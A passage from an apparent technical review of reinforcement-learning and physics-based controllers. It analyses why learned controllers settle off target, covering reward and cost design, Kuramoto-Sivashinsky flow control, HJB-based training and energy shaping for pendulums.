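That untested combination would also help with the cruise controller's problem. Replace the running cost in that section with $q|x-s| + \rho u^2$ and keep the plant $dx/dt = -ax+u$. At rest $u=ax$, so the cost of resting at $x$ is

$$c(x) = q\,|x-s| + \rho a^2x^2.$$

Below a positive setpoint, the slope of this cost is $-q + 2\rho a^2x$. If

$$q > 2\rho a^2 s,$$

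the slope is negative all the way up to the setpoint. Above it, both terms rise. The cheapest resting point is then exactly $s$, not merely close to it.

With $a=s=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, any error weight above 0.2 is enough. With squared error and $q=1$, the resting point was 0.909. Discounting raises the threshold to $2\rho a(a+\delta)s$, which is 0.24 for $\delta=0.2$.

If $q$ is below the threshold, the system stops short at $x=q/(2\rho a^2)$, which doesn't depend on the setpoint. With $q=1$, $a=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, this point is 5. The controller reaches every setpoint up to 5 exactly, but the system stops at 5 for setpoints of 6 or 10. A designer who tested only low setpoints would miss the problem.

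Absolute error has another price even when the control penalty is squared. Solving for the best undiscounted policy shows that when the state is a small distance $e$ below the setpoint, the control exceeds the holding control by about

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{q}{\rho} - 2a^2s\right)e}.$$

In the example with $s=1$, an error of 0.01 changes the control by 0.28, whereas the best policy for squared error would change it by 0.023. Measurement noise near the target would therefore move the actuator much more.

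### Accumulated error in the reward

To reduce the offset without the spikes, Wang and colleagues kept the squared cost and added a penalty on accumulated error. In the simpler version, the program starts adding up the absolute error after a set number of steps (125 in the car-following task) and penalises the square of the sum. The other version counts errors from the start but gives them a weight that rises during the episode. Adding up all errors equally had slowed training and sometimes kept it from converging.

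The extra penalty is much larger than the original squared term. If a 27 cm error lasted for the remaining 475 steps, the extra penalty would add about 73 to the undiscounted cost, while the squared term would add 0.05. As the table shows, both versions removed at least 96 percent of the offset without large spikes.

Wang and colleagues consider this easier to implement than an integrator on the actor's output, because it leaves the network unchanged. But the sum affects only the reward, so this isn't integral action in the classical sense. In the car-following task, the controller's inputs were the distance error, the speed difference and the following car's acceleration. A controller trained this way has no memory of past error, so an unknown constant disturbance would still push it off target. The tests didn't include such a disturbance.

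Leaving the sum out of the inputs also makes the critic's task harder, because the same state and control can produce a small penalty early in an episode and a large one later, and no input distinguishes the two cases. The simpler version also requires the designer to know roughly when the system will settle.

### Penalising changes in the control

If a designer includes an effort penalty only to keep the control smooth, a more direct option is to penalise changes in the control:

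$$c_k = q\,(x_k-s)^2 + \rho\,(u_k-u_{k-1})^2$$

When the system is at rest, the control is constant, so the second term is zero whatever the holding control is. The setpoint is then the resting point with the lowest cost, with or without discounting, and the designer doesn't need to know the holding control. The controller must receive its previous control as an input, because the cost depends on it.

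The idea is common in model predictive control, and Weber and colleagues derived their integrator from it. Agyei and colleagues list a learned controller that uses it, by Dutta and Upreti (2023), who trained DDPG on chemical processes with a weighted sum of absolute tracking error and changes in control.

This cost function doesn't by itself protect against an unknown disturbance. Suppose training without disturbances on the plant with $a=1$ produces the rule

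$$u_k-u_{k-1} = -k_1(x_k-s) - k_2(u_{k-1}-s).$$

The last term pulls the control towards the holding control for calm conditions. With a disturbance $d$, the two terms balance at an error of $k_2d/(k_1+k_2)$. If $k_1$ is four times $k_2$, the headwind of −0.5 leaves the system 0.1 below its target. Replacing the last term with $-k_2(x_k-x_{k-1})$ removes this offset, because the new term is zero at rest and the control then stops changing only when the error is zero. The result is a PI controller written in terms of changes.

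Integral action does not prevent learning failures either. The TD3 controller that settled at 100 on the Industrial Benchmark also worked by changing its control settings, and holding the output at 70 would have required no further change.

### Penalising departures from the holding control

The cruise-controller section mentioned another option, a penalty on the difference between the control and the holding control. Asadi and Heydari developed this approach for nonlinear systems that follow moving targets. They split the control into two parts:

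$$u = u_s + \Delta u$$

The first part comes from the equations of motion and keeps the system on target once the error is zero. The cost function penalises only the correction $\Delta u$, which goes to zero with the error. The total cost is therefore finite without discounting, so the controller avoids the offset that discounting can add. Asadi and Heydari also averaged the cost over randomly chosen targets during training, which let one controller follow new paths without retraining.

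The method depends on accurate equations. If a designer assumes that $a=1$ when it is really 1.2, and uses the optimal feedback for $q=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the system settles at 0.943 instead of 1.

A similar error appeared when Asadi and Heydari tested the method on a Delta robot, a machine with three arms that move a small platform. While the robot drew a circle, its average vertical error was 0.24 mm. They then almost doubled the platform's weight by attaching a 1 kg mass that the equations did not include. The vertical error rose to 1.24 mm, while the horizontal errors grew by less than 10 percent. The added weight acted as a constant downward disturbance, and the controller had no integral term to correct for it. Two classical controllers without integral action also became several times less accurate vertically.

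### How common offsets are in recent comparisons

The comparison by Agyei and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026, might suggest that learned controllers no longer settle away from their targets. In the standard tests, all four learned controllers and the classical one had a steady-state error of 0.00. After a constant disturbance hit the simulated chemical reactor, the learned controller TD3 returned to within 2 percent of its target in about 3.5 seconds, while the classical controller took 6 seconds. In the harsh underwater test, PPO had the largest error of the learned controllers, at 1 percent of the target.

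But all of these controllers had integral action, and the cost function also penalised the accumulated error, with ten times the weight of the control. An error of 0.01 that lasted for a 25-second episode would accumulate to 0.25. By the end, the penalty on the accumulated error would be 625 times the penalty on the error. The results therefore support integral action as a remedy, but they don't show how the same algorithms would have performed without it.

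Agyei and colleagues also trained each controller five times and reported only the best run. If half of all runs ended in an offset, all five would do so only about 3 percent of the time, so the best run would usually show no offset. On the Industrial Benchmark, reporting only the best run would have hidden the TD3 controller that settled 30 units above its target.

In experiments by Weber and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, DDPG without integral action left a measurable error in all four tasks. Even the best of the 550 such agents that Weber and colleagues trained had this error. Their 550 pairs of runs come closest to measuring how much integral action helps a typical agent, but the published distributions show overall tracking scores, not final offsets. A better estimate would require training the same algorithms with and without integral action and reporting the final offset of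 every run.

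## A chaotic flow equation with several resting states

Most of the controllers discussed so far held one or two quantities, such as a speed or a voltage, at a setpoint. A flame front or a flowing liquid has a value at every point in space, and the pattern can come to rest in more than one shape. A controller can therefore calm the flow without bringing it to the intended state. Researchers often study this problem with the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional model of flame fronts also used as a simple stand-in for turbulence.

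### Zero is not the only resting state

The equation describes a curve $v(y,t)$ that changes over time on a ring of length $L$:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = -v\frac{\partial v}{\partial y} - \frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial y^2} - \frac{\partial^4 v}{\partial y^4} + f(y,t)$$

Here $y$ is the position on the ring and $f$ is the forcing from the controller. The second derivative makes long waves grow, the fourth derivative damps short ones, and the term $v\,\partial v/\partial y$ transfers energy between them. A low-amplitude wave with wavenumber $k$ ($2\pi$ divided by its wavelength) grows at the rate $k^2-k^4$, so every such wave longer than $2\pi$ grows.

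Designers usually want the controller to bring $v$ to zero everywhere. Zero is a resting state because all the terms vanish there, but so is any other constant value. *HypeRL* (2025) trained controllers to hold −1 as well as 0, and neither target needs a steady nonzero control input to hold it. Other resting states are wavy. *Reinforcement-learning-based actuator selection method for active flow control* (2022) lists three for a ring of length 22. All these states are unstable at that length, so the uncontrolled flow never settles, but a controller could in principle stabilise any of them.

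Which one it stabilises depends partly on the reward. Zeng, Linot and Graham (2022), in *Data-driven control of spatiotemporal chaos with reduced-order neural ODE-based models*, penalised energy use instead of distance from zero. Their cost was the sum of the dissipation $D$ and the power input $P$:

$$D = \left\langle \left(\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial y^2}\right)^2 \right\rangle, \qquad P = \left\langle \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial y}\right)^2 \right\rangle + \langle v f\rangle,$$

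where the angle brackets mean an average over the ring. The controller had four jets, spaced a quarter of the ring apart. It brought the flow to a wavy resting state that the jets had to maintain, and Zeng and colleagues found that this state is related to one of the known resting states of the uncontrolled equation. The same group had seen similar behaviour in *Symmetry reduction for deep reinforcement learning active control of chaotic spatiotemporal dynamics* (2021), where the controller found a wavy state with low dissipation although nobody had told it that such a state existed.

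This is an offset from zero, but the cost does not define zero as the target. Multiplying the equation by $v$ and averaging over the ring shows that $D=P$ in any resting state, so the cost at rest is $2D$. This is zero for every constant $v$, so a flow resting at −1 has the same cost as one resting at 0. *Distributed Control of Partial Differential Equations Using Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids the ambiguity by training its controllers to drive the state to zero.

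The cost function is also lower for any constant state than for the wavy one, since only the wavy one dissipates energy. The position of the jets may explain why the controller didn't reach zero. A small wave that fits twice around a ring of length 22 can cross zero at all four jets. Each jet pushes equally on both sides of its centre, where the wave has opposite signs, so its effects cancel. The wave grows at a rate of 0.22, doubling about every 3 time units, whatever the jets do, so no smooth feedback law can hold the flow at zero with this layout. Eight equally spaced jets can hold it there, because some of them sit away from the wave's zero crossings.

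The controller might still have been able to settle the flow at a constant value other than zero, because such a flow carries the wave past the jets, which can then damp it. It isn't clear whether the four jets were strong enough to bring a chaotic flow to that state. The wavy state may have been the best one available, or training may have missed a better one.

### TD3 with and without a pretrained network

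In *Reinforcement Operator Learning (ROL)*, Ahmed, Babu and colleagues (2026) did make zero the target, and they gave the controller far more actuators. They represented a ring of length 100 by 64 points and let the controller push at each point with a strength between −1 and 1, so the state and the control each consisted of 64 numbers. They measured success by the energy $E$, the mean of $v^2$ over the points.

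They compared three controllers:

- TD3 alone.
- TD3 combined with a *neural operator*, a network that maps one whole curve to another. Here it mapped the state to a control. It learned from 2,000 examples that a model predictive controller had computed from a linearised version of the equation. TD3 then learned a correction of up to ±0.5 at each point.
- A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the classical controller that minimises a quadratic cost for the linearised equation.

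Both TD3 controllers trained for 40,000 steps, in episodes of 100 steps that each covered 0.01 time units. Ahmed and colleagues list one random seed for each, which suggests a single training run apiece. They tested every controller from five starting states for 80 steps and averaged the energy over the last ten:

| Controller | Final energy |
| --- | --- |
| TD3 alone | 1.123 ± 0.557 |
| TD3 with neural operator | 0.397 ± 0.137 |
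| LQR | 42.827 ± 1.944 |

The paper does not test the operator without TD3, so we can't tell how much the correction added. It also doesn't report how much control effort any controller used. The combined controller had a different reward, learning rate and noise level from TD3 alone, and any of these could account for part of its advantage.

Ahmed and colleagues call the final values steady-state energies, but the test was too short to show that the energy had settled. It lasted 0.8 time units, and even the fastest-growing small wave gains only 22 percent in height in that time. Their literature table lists a DDPG controller that took about 15 time units to reach its target on a shorter ring. The energy under TD3 may have levelled off above zero or may still have been changing when the test ended.

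The starting energy is also in doubt. The paper puts it at 42.8, but the published formula for the starting state gives about 0.6. The reported training rewards don't fit 42.8 either. Over an episode, the reward for TD3 alone is 50 times the total drop in energy, minus at most 1 for effort, so a drop from 42.8 to 1.1 would give a reward of about 2,085. TD3's reported final reward was −13.52, which implies that the energy rose by about 0.26. (Another passage gives a final reward above 250, which doesn't fit either starting energy.) Exploration noise may account for some of the rise during training, but if the tests also started near 0.6, TD3 left the flow with more energy than it started with.

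Another study in the same literature table reduced the energy from 1.68 to 0.00048 on a domain of similar length that was not a ring. The boundary conditions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a flow with an energy of 1.12 does not seem very calm.

A much better policy may exist, because the published simulation rule adds the control to the state at every step without multiplying it by the step length of 0.01. If the program does the same, the controller could output the negative of the state at each point. From a starting energy of 0.6, this would remove nearly all the energy within a few steps and earn a reward of about 30. In that case, TD3 did poorly because it failed to learn a better policy that was available.

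### Rewarding a drop in energy

The reward for TD3 alone was

$$r_t = 50\,(E_t - E_{t+1}) - 0.01\,\overline{u_t^2},$$

where $\overline{u_t^2}$ is the mean squared control. At first sight, energy appears to count 5,000 times as much as effort. But the reward depends on the change in energy, not on its level. A controller that holds the energy constant with no control earns exactly zero at every step, whether that energy is 0 or 40.

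To find how heavily the reward penalises energy that stays in the system, add up the discounted drops. Each $E_t$ after the first appears twice, once as the end of a drop with weight $-\gamma^{t-1}$ and once as the start of the next with weight $+\gamma^t$. Together these give

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (E_t-E_{t+1}) = E_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}E_t.$$

The controller cannot change $E_0$, so only the last sum matters. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor of 50 becomes a penalty of $50\times0.01=0.5$ per unit of energy at each step. This is a hundredth of the original factor, though still 50 times the weight on effort. Raising the discount factor makes the controller give more weight to later rewards, but it also weakens the penalty on energy relative to effort. With $\gamma=0.999$, the energy penalty would fall to 0.05.

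Reaching zero energy still earns the highest total reward. If the energy stays at 1.123 forever with no control, the total is zero. If it drops to zero at once, the total is about 56, minus a small penalty for control effort. Waiting one step before the drop loses 1 percent of this, or 0.56, which is equivalent to the standing penalty. Unlike in the cruise controller, the effort penalty doesn't favor staying away from the target, because holding the energy at zero needs no control. The reward therefore doesn't explain a final energy of 1.123.

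(These sums assume that the task continues forever. If training treats step 100 as the end, the penalty shifts towards the final state. Of the total weight of 50, about 18.5 then falls on the energy at step 100 and the remaining 31.5 on the steps before it.)

The reward for the combined controller contained a small incentive to stay away from zero. It doubled the weight on energy drops to 100, which makes the standing penalty 1 per unit of energy, and added a bonus of 0.05 times the average size of the neural operator's output. Ahmed and colleagues meant the bonus to encourage TD3 to rely on the operator, but TD3 can only affect the operator's output by changing the state that the operator receives. An operator trained to push the flow towards zero should produce a larger output when the flow is further away. The bonus can never exceed 0.05 per step, so it could offset the penalty on a resting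 energy of at most 0.05, about an eighth of the measured 0.397.

#### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding progress is an old way to speed up learning, because the controller gets an immediate signal when an action helps. The danger is that the extra reward changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that one form of extra reward is safe. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding

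$$\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$$

to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. This is called *potential-based shaping*. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so their discounted sum depends only on the starting state.

Setting $\Phi=-50E$ splits the energy-drop reward into a shaping term and a remainder:

$$50\,(E_t-E_{t+1}) = \underbrace{50E_t - 50\gamma E_{t+1}}_{\text{shaping}} \;-\; 0.5\,E_{t+1}$$

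The theorem implies that the full reward has the same optimal policies as a penalty of $0.5E_{t+1} + 0.01\,\overline{u_t^2}$ alone. A controller also can't increase its return by raising the energy and lowering it again, because discounting makes the later gain smaller than the earlier loss.

Under the theorem, shaping preserves the designer's original objective but can't supply a missing one. If a designer noticed that the energy-drop reward lacks the factor $\gamma$ and added it, giving $50E_t-49.5E_{t+1}$, the standing penalty would disappear. Only the penalty on effort would remain, so the best policy would be to do nothing. It is safer to write the standing penalty explicitly and add the shaping term separately. The designer can then choose how much energy matters without also changing how quickly the controller gets feedback.

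#### Why learning may slow down near zero

Even with a sound reward, random exploration becomes less useful as the flow approaches zero. If the actor outputs no control and the simulator adds the exploration noise (standard deviation 0.1) directly to the state, the noise raises the energy by 0.01 on average. It lowers the energy only if it opposes the current pattern strongly enough.

This happens in about 35 percent of steps at an energy of 1.12, 10 percent at 0.1, and about 0.003 percent at 0.01. The critic can also learn from steps that made things worse, so this doesn't prevent TD3 from improving, but it may have contributed to the remaining energy. An actor stuck on a lower peak of the critic's estimate could also have contributed. That was one suspected cause of the failure on the Industrial Benchmark.

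### Using physics to generate training data

Ahmed and colleagues used the equation to prepare a first guess at the controller. Earlier, *Physics-informed Dyna-Style Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control* (Liu and Wang, 2021) used it to produce more training data for TD3. In a *Dyna-style* method, the program learns a model of the system from real experience, then runs the controller in that model to generate simulated data. TD3 trains on both the real and simulated data.

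Liu and Wang trained their model to reduce two errors, the difference between its predictions and the recorded states and the amount by which its predictions violated the known equation. The program can calculate the second error even for states that the real system has never visited. The model supplied data for TD3 only after its prediction error had fallen below a threshold.

Their flow had four jets, and their reward was based on dissipation and power, like the one Zeng and colleagues used. With the physics-informed model, TD3 needed 30.2 percent as many real steps to reach an average return of −55. A model trained without the equation gave no benefit because it never became accurate enough to supply data.

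These results show that the model improved *sample efficiency*, the amount of real experience needed to reach a given score, but not that it removed an offset. Liu and Wang switched the model off once the return had passed −55, because its errors had begun to limit progress, and finished the training on the real system. They expected plain TD3 to catch up eventually, which would mean it was slow rather than stuck. The dissipation reward also has no single target, and with four jets a quarter of the ring apart, a smooth feedback law couldn't have held the flow at zero.

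Poor model data can have a more lasting effect. Liu and Wang varied how many steps the model predicted in a row and found that eight worked best. With 40 or more, the predictions drifted far from the real flow, and the resulting controllers were hard to improve even after the model was switched off.

Their test on the Burgers equation, a simpler flow model, is closer to a setpoint problem. The controller had to match a reference that varied slightly over time, and the reward penalised its distance from that reference. The physics-informed version reached the desired return after about 800 steps, while plain TD3 had not reached it after 1,400. Liu and Wang report that the physics-informed version needed 46.7 percent as many steps as plain TD3, which implies that plain TD3 took roughly 1,700. Here too, using the model sped up learning but didn't remove an offset.

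Later work makes similar claims about efficiency. *Learning a model is paramount for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning control* (2023) applies learned models to the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, again penalizing dissipation and power. *Interpretable and Efficient Data-Driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems* (Wolf, Botteghi and colleagues, 2024) uses short, readable equations as the model and tests them on other flows. *HypEMBER* (2026) reports smoother training and less variation between runs than a competing method when driving the flow to zero. To show that any such method removes an offset, researchers would have to train it and a model-free controller on the same reward until neither improves, then compare the states where the flow settles.

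#### Controllers that do approach zero

A model-free controller can bring the flow very close to zero. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* describes an experiment with eight jets on a ring of length 22 and a penalty on the squared distance from zero. SAC and PPO brought the distance close to zero soon after control began. A standard implementation of TD3 was unstable and scored worse over five training runs. Changing its training loss to penalise large critic errors less heavily raised its score to about that of SAC and PPO, without a model or any use of the equation.

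A variant of the experiment adds a constant wavy push of strength $\nu$. Zero is then a resting state only if the jets cancel the push. I estimate from the published jet shapes that canceling it at $\nu=0.216$ takes roughly 60 to 90 percent of the jets' maximum strength, depending on their positions.

A SAC controller trained only at $\nu=0$ could not bring this flow to the target, but one trained on many values of $\nu$ could. The effort penalty also matters here. In a linear calculation, the resting state with the lowest total penalty is a wave with a height of about 0.07 rather than zero.

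Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, compared TD3 with a controller built from learned models, using the same kind of wavy push. They checked one of the learned models against the real solver before using it, because a model can predict the flow well and still misjudge the effect of a change in the control. At a strength of 0.225, their controller's accumulated state cost averaged 361.58, against 409.56 for TD3, but the difference over eight starting states was too uncertain to show that either was better. Their controller needed 108 times fewer solver steps than the published training run for TD3, so the gain was again in efficiency.

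Neither controller's cost shows where the flow came to rest, and sensor noise makes the two costs harder to compare. When Kong and Fresca moved their controller to a weaker push of 0.121, it had almost twice the cost of TD3. In a separate test, removing the sensor noise cut their controller's cost from 136.19 to 65.14, so the noise accounted for about half of its apparent failure to reach zero. Filtering the sensor readings brought its cost close to TD3's without retraining.

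## The pendulum: objectives built from the equations of motion

In the flow experiments, the equations of motion mostly supplied training data or a first guess at the controller. Designers can also write the equations into the training objective or into the form of the controller, which may change where the system comes to rest. They often test such methods on a pendulum with a motor at its pivot:

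$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\sin\theta - b\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} + u$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle from hanging straight down, $b$ sets the friction and $u$ is the motor's torque, in units that make the maximum torque from gravity equal to 1.

To keep the pendulum still, the motor has to supply a torque of $\sin\theta$. Holding it at 45 degrees takes 0.71, but holding it straight down or upright takes none. Most of the pendulum experiments below use one of those two positions as the target. An effort penalty gives the controller no reason to settle away from either one, so these are easier tests than holding 45 degrees.

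### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation as a training loss

Take a system $dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)\,u$ with its target at $x=0$ and a running cost of $q x^2 + \rho u^2$. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest possible future cost from state $x$. Over a short time $h$, the system incurs the running cost and moves to a slightly different state, so

$$V(x) = \min_u \Bigl\{ (q x^2 + \rho u^2)\,h + V\bigl(x + (f+gu)\,h\bigr) \Bigr\}.$$

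For small $h$, the last term is $V(x) + V'(x)(f+gu)\,h$. Subtracting $V(x)$ from both sides and dividing by $h$ gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (HJB) equation:

$$0 = \min_u \Bigl\{ q x^2 + \rho u^2 + V'(x)\,(f + g u) \Bigr\}$$

The quantity in braces is the Hamiltonian from the cruise-control experiment, and as before it is smallest at $u = -gV'/(2\rho)$. Substituting this control leaves an equation for $V$ alone:

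$$q x^2 + V' f - \frac{(g V')^2}{4\rho} = 0$$

A *physics-informed neural network* (PINN) is trained to satisfy a known equation. Here the network represents $V$. The program picks random states, computes the left side of the equation at each one (the *residual*), and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the mean squared residual. It also penalises any nonzero $V(0)$. This training requires $f$ and $g$ but no recorded motion.

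### A zero loss with an unstable controller

The equation can have several solutions. For $dx/dt = x + u$ and a cost of $x^2 + u^2$, try $V = p\,x^2$. The equation becomes

$$(1 + 2p - p^2)\,x^2 = 0,$$

which holds for $p = 1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.414$ and for $p = 1-\sqrt2 \approx -0.414$. The control is $u=-p\,x$. With the first value, $dx/dt = -1.414\,x$ and the system returns to zero. With the second, $dx/dt = +1.414\,x$ and it runs away.

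Using one value of $p$ for positive $x$ and the other for negative $x$ also works, because both curves are flat at zero. That makes four solutions with a continuous slope. All four have $V(0)=0$ and a training loss of exactly zero, but only one brings the system to its target from both sides. In this example, a designer could reject the other three because they contain negative future costs, which are impossible when the running cost is never negative, but the loss doesn't include that condition.

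*Policy iteration* avoids the problem by solving an easier equation repeatedly. It starts with some controller, calculates that controller's future cost, derives a better controller from the result and repeats. In the example, the controller $u=-kx$ leads to

$$p = \frac{1+k^2}{2(k-1)},$$

and the next controller uses $k=p$. Starting from $k=2$, which is stable, $p$ goes to 2.5, then 2.4167, then 2.4142. Starting from no control at all, it goes to −0.5, then −0.4167, then −0.4142, which is the wrong solution. The starting controller therefore has to be stable already.

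*Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that exact policy iteration converges to the optimal value function when it starts from a stabilising controller. The proof assumes that the target needs no holding control. The paper's method for larger systems, PINN-PI, uses a neural network to solve the equation in each round. A faster version, ELM-PI, fixes the network's inner weights at random values and finds only the output weights, by least squares. On a test problem with a known answer, ELM-PI was far more accurate than PINN-PI in up to three dimensions. In six dimensions, ELM-PI's largest network had an error of 2.33 after almost 18 hours, while PINN-PI's errors stayed below 0.14.

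Meng and colleagues compared PINN-PI with three reinforcement learning algorithms on an inverted pendulum, a cart with a pole, and two simulated quadrotor drones. The three were PPO; HJBPPO, a version of PPO that uses the HJB equation to train its value network; and an algorithm that learned a continuous-time model of the system. The comparison didn't include TD3.

The paper calls the pendulum results comparable in one passage and a clear win for PINN-PI in another. On the three larger systems, PINN-PI reached the target in under two seconds, while the reinforcement learning controllers failed to stabilise the system and their accumulated costs kept growing.

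PINN-PI had advantages over its competitors besides the HJB loss. The program also linearised the equations around the target, calculated the best linear controller there for each round and penalised the network for departing from it. Meng and colleagues report that PINN-PI can produce unstable controllers without this penalty. The failure of HJBPPO on the larger systems also suggests that adding the HJB equation to the loss isn't enough. The comparison still reveals a weakness in common scoring rules. Most reinforcement learning controllers for the cart and pole keep the pole swaying around upright, which counts as success as long as the pole stays within a set range.

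Even a run that appears to have converged can fail. Two ELM-PI runs on the pendulum, with 50 and 100 hidden units, produced value functions that looked almost the same and had stopped changing after five rounds. The controller from the smaller network did not stabilise the pendulum. For the larger one, an automated proof tool confirmed that the value function decreases along every motion in a given region. (Another 50-unit controller in the same paper passed this check, so the random inner weights may have made the difference.)

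The proof leaves out a small area around the target, because the required decrease shrinks to zero there. A controller that rests slightly off target inside that area would still pass. The residual is also a weak test for a small offset. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the learned value function has the right shape but its minimum is at 0.01. The controller then brings the system to rest at 0.017, but the mean squared residual between −1 and 1 is only 0.0016.

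### Working backwards from a finite horizon

In *A Physics-Informed Learning Framework to Solve the Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control Problem*, Fotiadis and Vamvoudakis (2025) remove the wrong solutions by giving the problem an end time. The value function then depends on the time remaining and is known at the end time. Under their smoothness conditions, the resulting equation has only one solution.

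In the one-dimensional example with no cost at the end, $V=p(\tau)\,x^2$, where $\tau$ is the time remaining and

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = 1 + 2p - p^2, \qquad p(0)=0.$$

$p$ rises from zero towards 2.414 and never approaches −0.414. It reaches 0.76 at a horizon of 0.5, 1.69 at 1, 2.36 at 2 and 2.41 at 4. The system is stable only if $p$ is above 1, so a controller based on the 0.5 horizon would leave it unstable.

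Fotiadis and Vamvoudakis tested the method on a pendulum that had to return to hanging down. They trained a network for a horizon of one second and then extended it one second at a time, using the previous value function as the cost at the end. Each extension therefore covered only the added second. To judge the results, they put each value function into the original equation without an end time:

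| Horizon | Mean squared residual |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | 0.0453 |
| 2 seconds | 0.0041 |
| 3 seconds | 0.0026 |
| 4 seconds | 0.0022 |
| No end time (direct method) | 0.0122 |

The one-second horizon did worse than solving the original equation directly, but the longer ones did better. The direct method produced a value function with jumps, which Fotiadis and Vamvoudakis suggest could come from the multiple solutions. A network may have followed one solution in some states and another elsewhere.

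The table alone can't show that a method found the right solution, since a wrong solution can also have a residual of zero. A second test is more convincing because the optimal value function was known. Extending the horizon from 0.5 to 4 seconds reduced the residual from 0.77 to 0.00015 and brought both the value function and the controller close to the correct ones. Unlike policy iteration, the method doesn't need a stable controller to start from.

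### Starting with ordinary value learning

Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, use TD3 to find roughly the right solution before introducing an HJB equation. TD3 first trains its critics in the usual way, on recorded transitions. The program then gradually adds penalties for violating the equation and its boundary conditions.

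The first test was a randomly drifting point that the controller could push left or right. The goal was to reach $x=2$ within 2 time units, and the critic estimated the chance of success. The best policy is to always push right, and its exact chance of success is known. Over 200,000 updates, the weight shifted from the ordinary loss to the two physics penalties, with half of it shifted by update 50,000.

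Each method had ten runs. Policy iteration with a PINN succeeded in four and got much lower rewards in the other six. TD3 on its own learned the task in all ten, but its value estimates were less accurate than those from the successful PINN runs. The combined method also succeeded in all ten, and its value estimates were as accurate as those from the successful PINN runs.

The six failed runs had physics losses as small as those of the four successful runs. The reward here comes only on reaching the target, so a value of zero satisfies the equation at every point away from the target. A network's output can therefore stay near zero almost everywhere and rise steeply near the target, violating the equation at only a few sampled points. The ordinary TD3 loss, however, revealed the failures, because the failed runs' value estimates disagreed with what happened along recorded paths.

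TD3 reliably found a good policy, while training on the equation alone got stuck, which is the opposite of the usual account of model-free learning. However, the point only had to reach the target, so the test does not show where a system would come to rest under a controller.

In a harder simulated task, a car had to enter a controlled skid without spinning out or leaving the road. Hoshino and Nakahira kept the ordinary loss at full weight and added the physics penalties slowly, because increasing them too quickly had made the policy worse and sometimes pushed the critic towards the nearly flat solution.

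### Moving the lowest point of the energy

A different approach starts from where a pendulum naturally comes to rest. Friction drains its energy until it settles at a minimum of its potential energy, which is normally the hanging position. *Energy shaping* uses the motor to create a new energy minimum at the target. Suppose the motor acts like a spring of stiffness 10 that pulls towards a target angle $\theta^*$ of 45 degrees:

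$$u = 10\,(\theta^*-\theta)$$

The pendulum then moves as if its potential energy were

$$E(\theta) = 1-\cos\theta + 5\,(\theta-\theta^*)^2.$$

The spring term is lowest at 45 degrees, but gravity pulls the minimum of the sum down to 41.2 degrees. The pendulum therefore rests 3.8 degrees short. Adding $\sin\theta$ to the control cancels gravity and leaves only the spring energy, whose minimum is exactly at the target:

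| Control | Resting angle |
| --- | --- |
| $10\,(\theta^*-\theta)$ | 41.2° |
| $100\,(\theta^*-\theta)$ | 44.6° |
| $\sin\theta + 10\,(\theta^*-\theta)$ | 45° |
| $\sin\theta^* + 10\,(\theta^*-\theta)$ | 45° |

The last row shows that supplying the holding control for the target also works. Designers usually add a second term, $-K\,d\theta/dt$ with positive $K$, which acts as extra friction. This *damping* makes the pendulum settle sooner without changing where it settles.

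Sprangers, Lopes and Babuška (2012), in *Reinforcement learning for port-Hamiltonian systems*, let an actor-critic algorithm learn the energy and the damping. A *port-Hamiltonian* model describes a system by the energy it stores, how that energy moves between its parts, and how it enters or leaves. (The Hamiltonian here is the total energy, not the quantity in the HJB equation.)

The pendulum had to swing up from hanging and balance upright. Its motor was too weak to lift it in one swing, so it had to swing back and forth first. Four numbers described the learned potential energy, and 16 described the damping. In 50 simulated runs, the algorithm needed an average of about 40 three-second trials to find a nearly optimal controller. In 20 runs on a real pendulum, it needed about 60.

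Sprangers and colleagues built the learned energy from cosines of the pendulum's angle. Any energy built this way is flat at the upright position, so the controller outputs exactly zero when the pendulum is still there, which is the correct control for holding it upright. Training cannot change this, but it can make the upright position a maximum of the energy instead of a minimum, or create minima elsewhere.

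The learned energy had three minima, only one of them at the target. Sprangers and colleagues attribute the other two to the algorithm's attempts to swing the pendulum up in one movement. The pendulum could settle at either of these if it had too little energy to leave. The controller avoided this by learning negative damping in part of the range, which adds energy to the swing. Allowing negative damping meant giving up the general stability guarantee, but plots of the learned functions indicated that the pendulum was stable near upright.

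The curves are flat at the hanging position too. A pendulum that starts there perfectly still gets no torque and stays there, as far as possible from its target. A small push is enough to start the swing, and sensor noise would usually provide one.

#### Learning the shape of the energy

A controller can use gravity where it helps instead of cancelling it everywhere. In *Optimal Energy Shaping via Neural Approximators* (2021), Massaroli, Poli and colleagues trained one neural network to represent the added potential energy and another to represent the damping. They trained both with the adjoint method, which Poletti and colleagues later used for the flapping-wing drone.

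A simulation of a pendulum with a spring in its joint compared the learned controller with a conventional one that cancels gravity and the joint spring, then adds its own spring and damping. Both were tuned to minimize the same objective, which combined the distance from the target after three seconds with the total control effort. The learned controller used 16 percent less effort (13.28 against 15.73). It also ended slightly closer to the target, with the published scores corresponding to typical distances, angle and momentum combined, of about 0.012 for the learned controller and 0.019 for the conventional one.

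This comparison is fairer than most because both controllers had the same equations and the same cost. But the learned damping could vary with time, which may account for part of the advantage. At the target, the pendulum hangs down and the joint spring is relaxed, so neither controller had to supply a holding control.

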